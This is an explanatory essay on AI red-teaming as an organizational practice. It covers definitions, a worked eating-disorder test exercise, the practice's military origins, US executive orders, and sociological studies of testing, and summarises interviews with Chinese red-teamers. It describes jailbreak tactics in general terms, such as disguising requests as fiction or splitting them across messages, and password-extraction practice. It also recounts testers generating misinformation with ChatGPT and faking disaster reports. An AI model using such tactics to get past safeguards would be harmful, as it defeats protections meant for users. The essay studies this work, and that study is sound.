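# How AI Companies Test for Safety: Red-Teaming as an Organizational Practice

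## What is AI red-teaming, and why do social scientists study it?

AI red-teaming is the practice of testing an AI system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm, as an adversary or a careless user might. Most red-teaming today tests generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, and especially large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all have red teams. Smaller firms can hire specialist contractors, and volunteers and hackers do some red-teaming unpaid. Developers report some of what they learn in a system card, a document published with a model that describes its tests, safeguards and remaining risks.

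AI red-teaming has no settled definition. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, describe it as methodically probing a system as an adversary would, but acknowledge that its meaning is still unclear. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, treat deliberately provoking failures as its core. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, object to that emphasis. They see red-teaming as a collaborative exercise in critical thinking, open to lawyers and managers as well as engineers, in which a team asks what it did or failed to do that could cause trouble in real use. A company that adopts the narrower definition, provoking failures, can complete its red-teaming without anyone asking whether it should build the product.

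### One exercise, step by step

Suppose a company is preparing a chatbot for release. Someone first has to choose which harms to look for. Gillespie and colleagues point out that the usual categories closely resemble the ones social media platforms drew up for their moderators: graphic violence, hate speech, harassment, sexual content, terrorism, self-harm, child abuse, and misinformation. OpenAI said that for GPT-4 it started by guessing which areas carried the highest risk, tested those, and adjusted along the way. The team also needs a threat model, a statement of who might cause harm, how, and with what aim. Say the company picks eating disorders and writes down two cases. In one, a person wants the chatbot to write posts that encourage others to starve themselves. In the other, a person with a history of eating disorders simply asks for dieting advice.

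Then the testers write prompts, the messages a user types to the chatbot. Each tester takes on the persona and invents a plan for that person. A tester playing the malicious poster might disguise the request as fiction or spread it over several harmless-looking messages. A tester playing the dieter simply mentions her history, asks how to eat less, and sees whether the chatbot gives her a crash diet. Many teams also use automated tools, and Ren and colleagues describe some that both generate attacks and analyze the risk in the answers. Teams can also reuse a red-teaming dataset, a set of prompts that someone else wrote or collected to draw out bad behavior. AdvBench, a widely used dataset from 2023, has 500 entries.

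The tester, a colleague or another program then has to judge the outputs. In an early exercise at Anthropic, researchers told several hundred untrained crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly" and had the same people assess how harmful the answers were. Teams can measure the results with the attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that a judge counts as having produced a harmful output. If testers send 400 dieting prompts and the judge marks 12 answers as harmful, the rate is 3%. If a stricter judge also counts 20 answers that gave the crash diet with a health warning, the rate is 8% for the same chatbot.

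The tester then writes a report, which can be short. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) describes a 45-minute session for a research workshop. Participants practiced by coaxing a secret password out of a game-like system, then tried to get harmful behavior from a popular chatbot and wrote up the results on one page. The researchers modeled the page on the open-ended assignments that expert red-teamers receive. Only some of what a tester sees becomes a finding, a test result that the organization records as a problem to report, rank or fix.

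The blue team defends or fixes the system that the red team attacks. Majumdar and colleagues want organizations to track each issue, rank it by risk, fix it, and check that the fix has not caused a new problem. They call red-teaming without these steps a performance. The process is harder to complete for AI than for ordinary software, where changing a few lines of code often removes a flaw. Many well-known AI flaws have no known fix, according to Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*; researchers have tried for over a decade to stop doctored images from fooling image classifiers, with little progress. So the blue team may train the chatbot on better answers or put a filter in front of it, and accept that some flaws will remain. In the retest, the red team runs the old prompts again, several times each because a model can answer the same question differently,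 and adds new wordings. It should also ask some ordinary questions about food, to check that the chatbot has not started refusing harmless requests.

### Evaluations, audits and moderation

An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do or tends to do, usually with a score. Evaluators fix the questions beforehand and put the same ones to every model so that the scores are comparable. A red-teamer drops a question that doesn't make the model fail and tries something else. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) also separates the two by purpose. Ordinary benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) measure factual accuracy or performance on a task, while red-teaming datasets are built to bring out failures. In practice, red-team work becomes a scored evaluation when a team saves its best attacks and runs them against next year's model.

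Audits of algorithms usually look for a pattern in how a system treats people. Hofmann and colleagues, cited by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, found that language models assigned speakers of African-American English lower-prestige jobs and harsher criminal judgments than speakers of Standard American English. The researchers could show this by giving the models comparable inputs in the two dialects and counting the differences, without having to trick a model.

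Content moderators review material that people have already posted and decide whether it stays up. Red-teamers get an AI system to produce the material and then review it, so they read much of the same unpleasant content but also have to think it up. Ren and colleagues see the boundaries between red-teaming, auditing and moderation blurring as AI systems become more interactive, and they interviewed moderators and product managers as well as people whose job is red-teaming. Claims about what red-teamers think therefore depend a good deal on whom the researcher counts as a red-teamer.

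### From war games to chatbots

Researchers give two origins for the "red" in red-teaming. Majumdar and colleagues trace it to 1812, when the Prussian army adopted *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game by Lieutenant Georg Leopold von Reisswitz and his son, with blue pieces for the Prussians and red for the enemy. Gillespie and colleagues credit the US military, which assigned some of its own forces to play the Soviet side during the Cold War. Both accounts can be right if the colors are older than the phrase. Majumdar and colleagues also describe Cold War simulations at the RAND Corporation, a research organization working for the US government, with a red Soviet team and a blue American one.

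Military red teams often targeted a plan or a belief. After the 1973 Yom Kippur War, which Israeli analysts had failed to foresee, Israeli intelligence set up a unit called *Ipcha Mistabra*, "the opposite side", to argue against prevailing assumptions. The Pentagon created formal red-team units after the September 11 attacks, and a school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to question their own side's thinking.

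Computer security adopted the method in the 1980s, when the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, began sending teams to attack classified systems as an outsider would. Over time these teams also tested locks on buildings and sent staff fake emails. They developed practices that AI testers mostly lack, such as written rules of engagement agreed in advance and formal procedures for reporting flaws to the people who can fix them.

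When ChatGPT was released in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term "red-teaming" unless they had worked in the military or in security, Majumdar and colleagues recall, although Anthropic's researchers had published their crowdworker exercise earlier that year. Less than a year later, more than 2,000 volunteers attacked language models at DEF CON, a hacker conference. The object of the attack had also changed, because a chatbot's words are often the harm themselves, whereas an intruder in a computer network uses words on a screen to steal or break something.

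Researchers disagree about how much AI red-teaming should keep from its origins in computer security. Sinha and colleagues want the two fields to merge. They draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on computer-security red teams. The AI papers did not report agreeing on terms before an engagement or scanning the wider system for weak points, and none of the security papers described an attack on an AI component. Published papers are a rough guide to what company teams do, but the gap matters because a real attacker will target whichever part is weakest. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that people trained to picture a hostile attacker tend to overlook the harms that users encounter in ordinary use. In the eating-disorder example, a team with only that training would test for the malicious poster but might never think of the dieter.

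### The 2023 executive order and its repeal

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which let the US government demand red-team results. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy noted that this definition was broader than the usual one in security because it did not necessarily require adversarial attacks.

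Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to impose the reporting duty within 90 days under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. The duty applied to companies developing, or intending to develop, large general-purpose models with potentially dangerous abilities. Until officials wrote a better threshold, that meant any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. These companies had to give the government the results of red-team tests that followed guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency. Until that guidance existed, they had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on four dangers: help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software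 to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Read literally, this did not require a company to report on a danger it had never tested for. The reporting clause also did not require anyone to publish the results.

The order lasted less than fifteen months. President Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, along with 77 other orders and memoranda, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). His stated reasons concerned diversity programs, the border and climate policy, and AI appears in the document only in this order's title.

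His own approach is voluntary. In June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to design a scheme under which developers may give the government access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Nondisclosure terms apply, and the order rules out using the scheme to create mandatory licensing. Biden had asked for developers' own test results, whereas this scheme lets developers share the model itself. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, takes a different approach. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the AI governance research organization GovAI, explains that the state relies on developers to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives public bodies power to check the claims.

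### What social scientists ask

Companies advertise red-teaming when they launch products, business customers want chatbots that behave properly, and governments have written the practice into policy. Yet very few of the people who rely on red-teaming have seen it done. This combination of wide reliance and little firsthand knowledge has attracted sociologists, researchers in human-computer interaction (the study of how people build and use computer systems), and scholars of science and technology studies (the study of how people and institutions make scientific and technical knowledge).

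Social scientists also study red-teaming because of what happened with content moderation. Social media companies at first let their own engineers and other employees decide what to remove, following a rule that was roughly "Feel bad? Take it down". Those employees often underestimated the harms facing women and minorities, and outsiders learned late who was doing the work and how it harmed them. Gillespie and colleagues think AI companies could repeat this history faster.

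Social scientists study who takes part in red-teaming, what counts as a finding, and how organizations use the results. Who takes part matters because testers look for harms they can imagine. Zhang and colleagues list contracted experts, permanent employees, volunteers, crowd workers and end users, who differ greatly in pay, training and freedom to refuse. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue from 22 interviews that testers construct harmfulness through their choices of prompts, categories and measures, rather than finding it ready-made. Sociologists had made similar arguments about the testing of other technologies long before chatbots. Organizations can use the results to fix a system, satisfy a regulator or reassure a customer. Some critics suspect that reassurance is the main purpose and call the practice security theater, meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them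 much safer.

Hardly any of these researchers have watched a company red team at work. Industry projects are confidential, and academic teams keep their work private until publication, so Alvarado Garcia and colleagues relied on interviews. Employees and contractors often sign non-disclosure agreements. Companies also have little reason to let researchers in, since a published failure can damage their reputation. When Zhang and colleagues surveyed the field in 2024, they found few studies, if any, of red-teaming itself. Researchers since then have mostly worked from public documents, such as system cards, and from interviews with people they could reach. Ren and colleagues, for example, found their 17 interviewees, all working in China, through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, and then asked them to suggest others. This recruiting favors people who have contacts and are willing to talk, and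 their memory and contracts limit what they can say. Some of the best-placed scholars work for the companies. Two organizers of the 2024 workshop led red-teaming at OpenAI and Microsoft, and Gillespie and his co-authors are at Microsoft Research, though they state that their essay uses no internal Microsoft information and is not based on any particular empirical study.

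## What had sociologists already learned about testing?

Sociologists studied how engineers test missiles, jet engines and spacecraft long before anyone tested a chatbot. Much of that work began in the 1980s, when scholars who had written about laboratory experiments turned to technology. *Put to the Test* (Marres and Stark 2020) repeats the sociologist Trevor Pinch's formula that tests are to technology as experiments are to science. Other sociologists studied why organizations write plans, submit to audits and get used to bad news. People who write about AI red-teaming borrow from both groups, often in a sentence or two, so it is easy to lose track of what the sociologists claimed and where their ideas no longer apply.

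### Does the test resemble real use?

In *Testing—One, Two, Three … Testing!* (1993), Pinch examined how engineers test a technology in one setting and infer from the result how it will behave in use. The inference holds only if the two settings are alike in the ways that matter, and somebody has to judge that they are. Any two settings differ somehow, so anyone who dislikes the result can nearly always point to a difference and say it matters. Pinch applied this to tests before a technology goes into use, during use, and after a failure, when investigators try to recreate what went wrong.

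There was a similar dispute early in the history of the space shuttle Challenger, which Pinch also studied. Its booster rockets came in sections, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them. In 1977 engineers at Morton Thiokol, the manufacturer, pumped water into a booster casing at high pressure. The designers had expected the pressure to squeeze the joint shut, but the joint opened slightly. Thiokol's engineers did not think this would cause serious trouble in a launch. Some engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, who had the same measurements, thought it would, and wrote memos calling the design unacceptable.

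The same problem arises when a chatbot gives harmful answers to 3% of a red team's prompts. That figure supports a claim about safety only if the prompts resemble what real users will type, and a company and its critics can disagree about that even when they accept the same results. Pinch's point applies much less when testers study the product in use, with its real filters and conversations, because they then have little to infer.

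### Who trusts the test

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, studied how the United States established the accuracy of its nuclear missiles. The Air Force fired test missiles from Vandenberg in California at Kwajalein in the Marshall Islands, but in a war the missiles would have flown north over the Arctic toward the Soviet Union, a path nobody had tried. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964 and a supporter of bombers, made doubts about missiles part of his campaign. MacKenzie held that tests are "always open to challenge", as Marres and Stark quote him, but that people mostly accept them anyway. He attributed this to convention, in which accredited specialists agree on what counts as adequate testing and most others go along.

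*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) describes how doubt about a technology varies with people's distance from the work. The people who produce the data have doubts because they know how they arrived at the numbers. Managers who rely on the numbers without producing them are confident. People who distrust the institution or favor a rival technology are doubtful again. MacKenzie therefore calls it an oversimplification to think that the people closest to a technology trust it most and the ignorant fear it. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the line dips in the middle, which gives the trough its name.

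The bottom axis mixes closeness to the work with politics, as a member of a university reading group objected in a blog post, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007). Goldwater's doubts had a lot to do with bombers and an election, and a bomber general could know a great deal about missiles and still disparage them. Insiders have interests too. MacKenzie, quoted in a student paper on MIT OpenCourseWare, says that people in the missile world worried less from day to day about Armageddon than about "getting the job done, preserving one's autonomy and good reputation" and winning the next contract.

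If the trough applies to AI, red-teamers should have more doubts than the product managers and customers who read the system card. A survey could check this. The trough would be the wrong model if the testers turned out to be the most confident people in the company, or if confidence depended more on a person's employer than on their closeness to the testing.

### Firing birds into jet engines

Downer's *Epistemological Chicken* (2009) describes the best-known example in this literature, the bird test that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires before it certifies a new jet engine. Engineers run the engine on an outdoor stand until the tips of the fan blades are moving at close to the speed of sound. Then they use a compressed-air cannon to fire a dead, unplucked four-pound bird, often a chicken, into the engine at 200 knots. For very large engines, the bird weighs eight pounds.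 In further tests, they fire eight 1.5-pound birds in quick succession, and sixteen three-ounce birds.

The engine fails the big-bird test if it catches fire, breaks up, throws blade fragments through its casing or will not shut down. In the test with smaller birds, it also fails if it loses more than a quarter of its output or stops working within five minutes.

Nearly every detail of the test trades realism for something engineers can afford and repeat. The FAA fixes the weight of the bird but not the species. Chickens are cheap and easy to get, but they aren't the birds jet engines usually hit in flight, and birds of the same weight differ in shape and density. After a cormorant wrecked an American Airlines engine in 2004, the airline's spokesperson explained that a cormorant is "chunkier, meatier" than a "looser, watery bird". Engineers partly agree, since small changes in density can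 alter how much of the bird each blade cuts through. The tests also represent flocks poorly. The rules require sixteen small birds, one after another, but one airliner left 430 dead starlings on a runway in Dallas. The tests include no volley of large birds, although geese fly in flocks.

Critics also want the cannon to fire birds at 250 knots, the speed limit for aircraft below 10,000 feet. The FAA replies that 200 knots is the harder test because it puts the most stress on the critical part of the blade. The Air Line Pilots Association calls this an unproven assumption. Downer concluded that both sides ultimately rely on untested assumptions.

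Deciding whether an engine has passed also takes judgment. Downer explains in a second version of the essay that the FAA can call a result "unrepresentative" and allow a retest if an engine fails because two birds hit the same blade. It can also order a retest if the engine passes but the birds missed the spots they were supposed to hit. This is sensible if the aim is to treat every manufacturer alike, but two birds from a real flock can easily hit the same blade.

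In January 2009 a US Airways jet hit a flock of Canada geese after leaving LaGuardia Airport, lost power in both engines and came down on the Hudson River. Everyone survived. The engines had passed their tests, but the tests did not require an engine to keep running after swallowing a goose. An engine passes the large-bird test if it shuts down safely, which is little help when geese hit both engines. Nine years earlier, *Jet Engine Certification Standards* (Eschenfelder, 2000), written for the pilots' association, had stated that no engine in the world was certified to keep running after swallowing a goose.

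The accident also drew attention to the engine's core, where the fuel burns. The existing rule covered bird strikes on the fan blades at the front but not on the core, according to Aerospace Testing International's *FAA proposes new engine test for bird ingestion*. At full power the fan tends to fling debris outward, away from the core, so the most violent-looking test was fairly gentle on the part that failed over New York. The FAA proposed another test at a lower fan speed, with the bird traveling at 250 knots, the speed critics had wanted. Gilbert (2023) reported in *Bird Ingestion Test Rule Stems from ‘Miracle on Hudson’* that the requirement became final that year.

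Downer does not conclude that flying is dangerous. Jet engines regularly take in birds without trouble, and he thinks a rare ditching in the Hudson is probably acceptable in exchange for cheap travel. In his later book, *Rational Accidents*, Downer (2024) credits the safety of airliners to practices that other industries would struggle to copy. Manufacturers change their designs slowly and learn from an enormous number of flights, including the ones that crash. AI developers replace their models every few months, so some of what they learn quickly goes out of date. But a popular chatbot accumulates use faster than any airliner, and its developer can test the model that users will get, while engine makers test a carefully prepared specimen.

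Researchers can measure whether standardizing a red-team exercise sacrifices as much realism as standardizing a bird-strike test. If a fixed list of prompts predicted users' later reports of a particular harm as well as open-ended attacks did, Downer's trade-off would hardly matter for that harm.

### Audits and fantasy documents

The FAA delegates much of its certification work to the manufacturers, so it has to judge whether their people deserve its trust, as Downer (2009) explains in *Watching the Watchmaker*. Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, worried about where arrangements like this lead. His book *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997) is about Britain in the 1980s and 1990s, when auditing spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental management.

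Power noticed that auditors increasingly checked an organization's system of controls rather than the work itself. An environmental auditor, for example, might check that a factory has targets, records and a responsible manager without having to sample the river. Organizations respond by producing what auditors can check. Some keep the paperwork separate from the real work, while in others staff start doing whatever leaves a good record. In both cases the audit reassures outsiders, and when a scandal shows that the reassurance was misplaced, the usual response is more auditing.

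Red-teaming would not be a ritual in Power's sense if the checkers examined the model as well as the procedures and sometimes ruled against the company. An outside tester who reran a developer's attacks, got a worse result and delayed the release would be a good counterexample.

The American sociologist Lee Clarke made a related argument about plans in *Mission Improbable* (1999). When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, the consortium in charge of the first response had a plan for a very large spill. Under the plan, equipment was to arrive within five hours, but it took more than twice that long. Clarke argues that the planners had no experience to plan from, because nobody had ever cleaned up a spill of that size in open water. He calls such plans fantasy documents, and says they lead the public and the organization itself to believe that the danger is under control.

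He found that planners often rely on a comparison. At the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, the power company had to show that people could escape a meltdown. It treated the evacuation as similar to emergencies and traffic that people already knew how to handle. In Pinch's terms, this was a judgment of similarity, and it had very little evidence behind it. The county government refused to take part, so the company proposed having its own employees direct the traffic. The plant never went into commercial operation.

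Clarke accepts that many plans are practical. A hospital's plan for a power cut, for example, draws on many past power cuts. To decide whether an AI company's safety plan is a fantasy document, one would ask whether anyone has carried out its measures, whether the staff and equipment exist, and whether a drill has ever led the company to rewrite it. If all three are true, the plan is not a fantasy document, even if its language is reassuring.

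### How NASA got used to the warnings

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed the rules, though she had begun her research expecting to find that they had broken them under pressure to keep to schedule.

On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, hot gas eroded an O-ring, which was not supposed to happen. Engineers reported the damage, investigated it, calculated how much erosion the ring could take and formally accepted the risk. The shuttle flew again and came back. When erosion recurred, they had seen and explained it before. Engineers followed the same steps when later flights had worse damage. Each decision looked reasonable to the people making it, and the amount of damage they were prepared to accept grew.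 Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

The night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest launch so far. The forecast was below freezing. NASA managers asked for the evidence, and the engineers had little data from such low temperatures. They also had to admit that gas had leaked past a seal on a warm day. Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice.

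One objection to Vaughan's account is that some people had not got used to the damage. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had warned in a 1985 memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order". Vaughan answers that engineers who worried in private still treated the joint as an acceptable risk in the formal reviews. This is a fair reply, but it makes her account depend more on what happened in those reviews than on what people believed.

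In *Anatomy of a disaster*, Downer (2010) uses Aloha Airlines Flight 243, whose fuselage failed in the air in 1988, to argue that some accidents involve no error. Engineers can hold reasonable beliefs, test them properly and still be wrong. Unlike Vaughan's explanation, Downer's does not require a trail of earlier warnings.

Someone applying Vaughan's idea to an AI company would need to show that, over a series of releases, the company moved its limit each time a model crossed it and recorded its reason. One bad launch would not be enough. A company that kept its limit and held the model back would be a counterexample, as would one whose staff knew that a model was over the limit and concealed it.

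### Two kinds of decoupling

Vaughan's engineers did roughly what their procedures required. Many organizations do not, and in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained why this can be stable. Organizations need the approval of governments, customers and professional bodies, so they adopt the offices and policies that those bodies expect. These policies often suit the daily work badly, so organizations let the work depart from them and avoid looking too closely. Meyer and Rowan often cited American schools, which took great care over teachers' certificates and pupils' grade levels but seldom inspected lessons.

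In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell described a second kind of gap, in which an organization carries out its policy faithfully but does not achieve the policy's purpose. They expected this gap to become more common because outside monitoring makes it harder for organizations to ignore their own rules but does little to show whether the rules work.

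In red-teaming, the first kind of decoupling would occur if a company promised to red-team every model and skipped one. The second would occur if a company red-teamed every model for weeks, at great expense, while its users came to harm in ways the tests did not cover. Critics sometimes confuse the two, though they require different evidence. Work logs, staffing records and release dates can rule out the first. Ruling out the second requires showing that testing reduces harm, for example by comparing similar products that were tested more and less. Few companies publish anything that would make this possible. The lack of proof that red-teaming works does not show decoupling either, since that proof would be missing even if red-teaming worked very well.

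### When the test changes what it tests

Marres and Stark think the older studies neglected what a test generates, and they want sociologists to study that rather than the question the test settles. MacKenzie opens his essay on missile tests with the people of Kwajalein, whom the Pentagon had moved off their island and crowded onto a tiny one nearby, without a reliable water supply. His analysis then concentrates on specialists and their conventions and leaves out the islanders. Marres and Stark argue that engineers now often run tests in streets and hospitals and on online platforms, and alter those places to do so.

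Sociology Lens' *Put to the test* summarizes the journal issue that their essay introduced and gives two examples. Marres studied trials of intelligent vehicles on open roads in London, Coventry and Milton Keynes. The engineers wanted to evaluate vehicles and road users, but she argues that the trials could test society too. Another contributor, Coombs, studied the stress tests that financial regulators run on banks. Nobody can yet say whether these predict the next crisis, so Coombs asks instead whether they let regulators act in ways they otherwise could not. The same question applies to red-teaming. A test that predicts badly might still give someone inside a company grounds to stop a launch.

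Marres and Stark count music demos, first dates and draft manuscripts as tests, a definition so broad that it excludes little. Their stronger claim, that tests modify society, is easier to check. It does not apply when a red team attacks an unreleased model on a closed system and the results change neither the product nor anybody's behavior. It applies much better when a developer releases a model early to see how the public uses it.

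Grill (2024) applies this line of thought to AI models in *Constructing Capabilities*, a paper for FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Grill says that companies, researchers and journalists construct a model's capabilities through the tests they choose and the demonstrations they stage, and that other people contest the result. People in the industry, by contrast, usually talk about capabilities as fixed quantities that a test measures.

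Google's launch of its Gemini Ultra model in December 2023 is the main example. Google summed up the model's "general" capability as 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, against 86.4% for OpenAI's rival model. Grill warns that such scores can vary widely with how testers prompt the model. Google's technical report says that Gemini reasoned through each question 32 times and pooled the answers, while the rival's score came from a simpler method. With that simpler method, Gemini scored 83.7%, below its rival.

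Grill sees a conflict of interest in AI testing because the companies with the most to gain control much of it. When Microsoft researchers described a model in 2023 as an early version of artificial general intelligence, critics pointed out that they lacked the data to check the claim. The money at stake is large. One mistake in a demonstration of Google's chatbot Bard took about $100 billion off the company's market value in a day.

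Grill also argues that a capability depends on the person using the model. One ChatGPT user got a correct diagnosis that doctors had missed, but someone with different symptoms and wording might get nonsense. So a failed red-team attack may reflect the tester's limited skill as much as the model's safety.

Grill worked from news reports, company announcements and other public material, and calls the analysis partial. Grill's account also does not imply that test scores are arbitrary. A change of method moved Gemini's score by six points, but no change of method would have raised a 2019 model's score to 90%. The account would be a poor guide to any capability that evaluators with no stake in the result could confirm using their own questions and a scoring method announced in advance.

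## How does a red team work inside a company?

Outsiders who study an AI company's red team have much less to go on than the sociologists who studied missiles and the space shuttle. Those sociologists could read memos, test records and the reports of official inquiries. The interviews that deal most directly with red teams' workplaces are 17 that Ren and colleagues conducted in China and published in 2025 at CSCW, a conference on cooperative work and computing. They asked about a typical day, the harms each person looks for, the tools they use and how they get on with other departments. Several interviewees described small, junior teams that received a nearly finished product and worked for managers who did not want much bad news about it.

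### The 17 interviewees

Ten interviewees worked for technology companies, five were university researchers, and two had ties to both a university and a government body. The company group included full-time red-teamers, engineers who did red-teaming on top of their main job, a product manager, and two people from firms that attack other organizations' systems for a fee. They mostly tested everyday applications rather than the large models underneath. One team had an app for trying on clothes and makeup virtually, another had a bot that writes comments under social media posts, and others worked on online shopping, school lessons and therapy. The interviewees were 19 to 35 years old, with a median age of 26, and only two were women.

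Ren and colleagues list 17 participants, but they were still revising their questions during the first two interviews and treat only the other 15 as the formal study. They report that 11 of those 15 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available. They also report that 11 people described testing that began after developers had built the software, and that four described testing just before release. Together, these two groups could make up the whole formal study, but the four may be among the 11, and five of the 15 participants were university researchers, who may never have worked on a product launch. Neither figure is an estimate of how many Chinese companies test late.

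Two of the researchers labeled passages in the transcripts, producing 266 labels in 31 categories. The team drew three themes from these, which it named organizational resistance, mediocrity and inertia. The quotations are in the interviewees' own words.

### Where the work comes from

The teams in the study mostly followed the usual steps, from guessing what could go wrong to proposing fixes, but their first guesses came from different sources. University researchers usually make theirs alone, from published work or their own expertise. Company testers often get theirs from a developer who lets slip where the weak spots are, a client who explains what it is worried about, or a manager who hands out a checklist. One contractor's firm looks for especially aggressive users and places them among the professional testers to cause disruption.

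A red-teamer at a technology company said that in a typical day he reads about new AI systems and threats, plans tests with colleagues, sets up the test environment, simulates attacks, and writes a report. He then sends the problems and his suggested improvements to the relevant departments. By suggesting improvements, he does part of the blue team's job too. The engineer who worked on the try-on app said that her colleagues divide up the app each day, attack the parts assigned to them, and then work out where and how to fix what they found. Combining testing and repair takes fewer people. It could also make testers less interested in flaws they don't know how to fix, though Ren and colleagues did not study this.

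Most interviewees found automated tools inaccurate or badly matched to their work. The exception was a 28-year-old contractor who had to flood a system with misinformation. He found few good false stories on the web, so he had ChatGPT write many versions of each. His teammates copied the method, and he said the red team then began to lead in exercises the blue team had dominated.

Few of the testers drew on research about users. When Ren and colleagues asked whom they were protecting, one said people who believe things easily, another said teenagers, and a third said only the customers of her company's platform. The contractor with the ChatGPT method did have a survey, which found that older people who received one false weather or disaster alert were unlikely to trust the technology again. A team that knew this would presumably treat a false alert as much more serious than a team that counted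 it as one wrong answer among thousands.

### Letting the blue team win

The resistance Ren and colleagues describe has a lot to do with timing. When a red team starts work on a product that is almost done, every serious finding means redoing something the company has already paid for. The blue team can easily fix a rude answer by adding a filter, but a flaw in the basic design could delay the launch.

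The same contractor said his boss hinted on the fifth day of one exercise that they should let the blue team win to avoid a lot of trouble later. He had felt pressure from the start, when the boss implied that the testers should not be too harsh.

Another contractor, aged 22, said his team was testing weather-prediction software and got in through a back door. They paused the sensors connected to the AI system and made up reports of weather disasters, with some entertaining details. The leaders at first thought the fake reports might help promote the product on social media, but later they were furious and ordered the team to stop attacking. Various managers hinted that this way of testing could not continue. He said the defenders could not fix the flaw because it lay in the system's architecture.

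The dispute over the try-on app was milder. Testers simulated heavy server traffic and weak network connections, which is closer to ordinary performance testing than to an attack. The early results fell short of Apple's App Store requirements, and the staff joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides. But the director could not just tell the testers to ease off, because the app still needed Apple's approval.

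The two strongest cases both come from contractors, so they may be weaker evidence about in-house teams. A boss at a testing firm may go easy on a client so that it hires the firm again, a reason the head of an in-house team might not have. The two men may also have worked on the same project, since both mention weather software and a red team of six, and Ren and colleagues found some interviewees through the recommendations of others. The study also has only the testers' side of these disputes. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues chose interviews for their own study because interviews show why people do things as well as what they do, but the testers here could explain only their own reasons and had to guess at their managers'.

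### The second least compliant company

Ren and colleagues use "mediocrity" to describe companies that find harms and are willing to act on them, but deal only with the worst, often to keep regulators away. Their main example is the keyword list. The tester whose company ran the social media bot was on a team of four, each watching for a different set of banned words in the bot's comments. The team met to coordinate but talked only about the keywords. An outside expert who tested a chatbot for the government got a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by agencies and by firms that monitor online opinion. He wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them.

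Lists of banned words are quick to check and leave a clear record, but they can miss a harmful response that contains none of those words. For example, a chatbot could give a crash diet to someone with a history of eating disorders.

One participant in the study, a 27-year-old woman who worked on AI-generated content for a shopping platform, said that violations were common in the industry and regulators were unlikely to single out her company, so it put shareholders first. It would not be the least compliant company, she said, but "we'll aim to be the second least". She thought the safest company would have to sacrifice customer experience. If regulators punish only the worst offender, a company only has to do better than one rival, and the standard for everyone else depends on how bad that rival is. This is one employee's description of her employer's attitude, and the study doesn't include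 her managers' views.

The team behind a therapy product did more than the minimum. One of its engineers said that when a user helping with the tests showed signs of distress, the team met them in person and arranged for a counselor. He considered this a duty because the users were helping the company.

### Thinking like the developers

Some red teams find few flaws because of how they work, not because the product is safe. Ren and colleagues call this inertia. One interviewee said that red-teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for the flaws that the training method suggests. The developers have already prepared for those flaws, so the testers fall into what he called a defense trap and become less creative.

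This is plausible, but it came from a university researcher, who may not have been describing a company he had worked in. Closeness can also help a red team. Someone who knows how a model works can find faults that a stranger would need months to find, and the AI company's worst adversary could be a former employee. In Ren's study, the red team that caused the most alarm was made up of outsiders, but the defenders couldn't repair what it found.

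In the second case of inertia, the expert who tested the government chatbot said a manager told the team to use its imagination and avoid any attack already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed those. Ren and colleagues see this as a limit on what the testers could try. The manager's assumption was also risky, because developers often block a known attack but not close variants of it, and a fix can stop working after the next update. A tester could have checked a sample of old attacks in an afternoon.

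Domain experts can narrow the testing too, when a company consults them in place of users. The therapy team brought in psychologists, who knew how patients respond to a therapist but had little experience of how people respond to software. They recommended standard questionnaires. The questionnaires were sound, but users who received them from a chatbot were often confused or annoyed, and long ones could make them anxious, so the team shortened them.

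### Six juniors against seventeen engineers

Red teams in the study were often small and had little standing. On the 28-year-old contractor's government project, six junior testers faced a blue team of seventeen senior engineers. The contractor linked this imbalance to the pressure to go easy, since testers had to criticize a larger, more senior group in the same exercise. A 20-year-old who tested AI for a research institute said his red team was made up of four part-time interns. Interviewees reported team sizes from four people to fifty.

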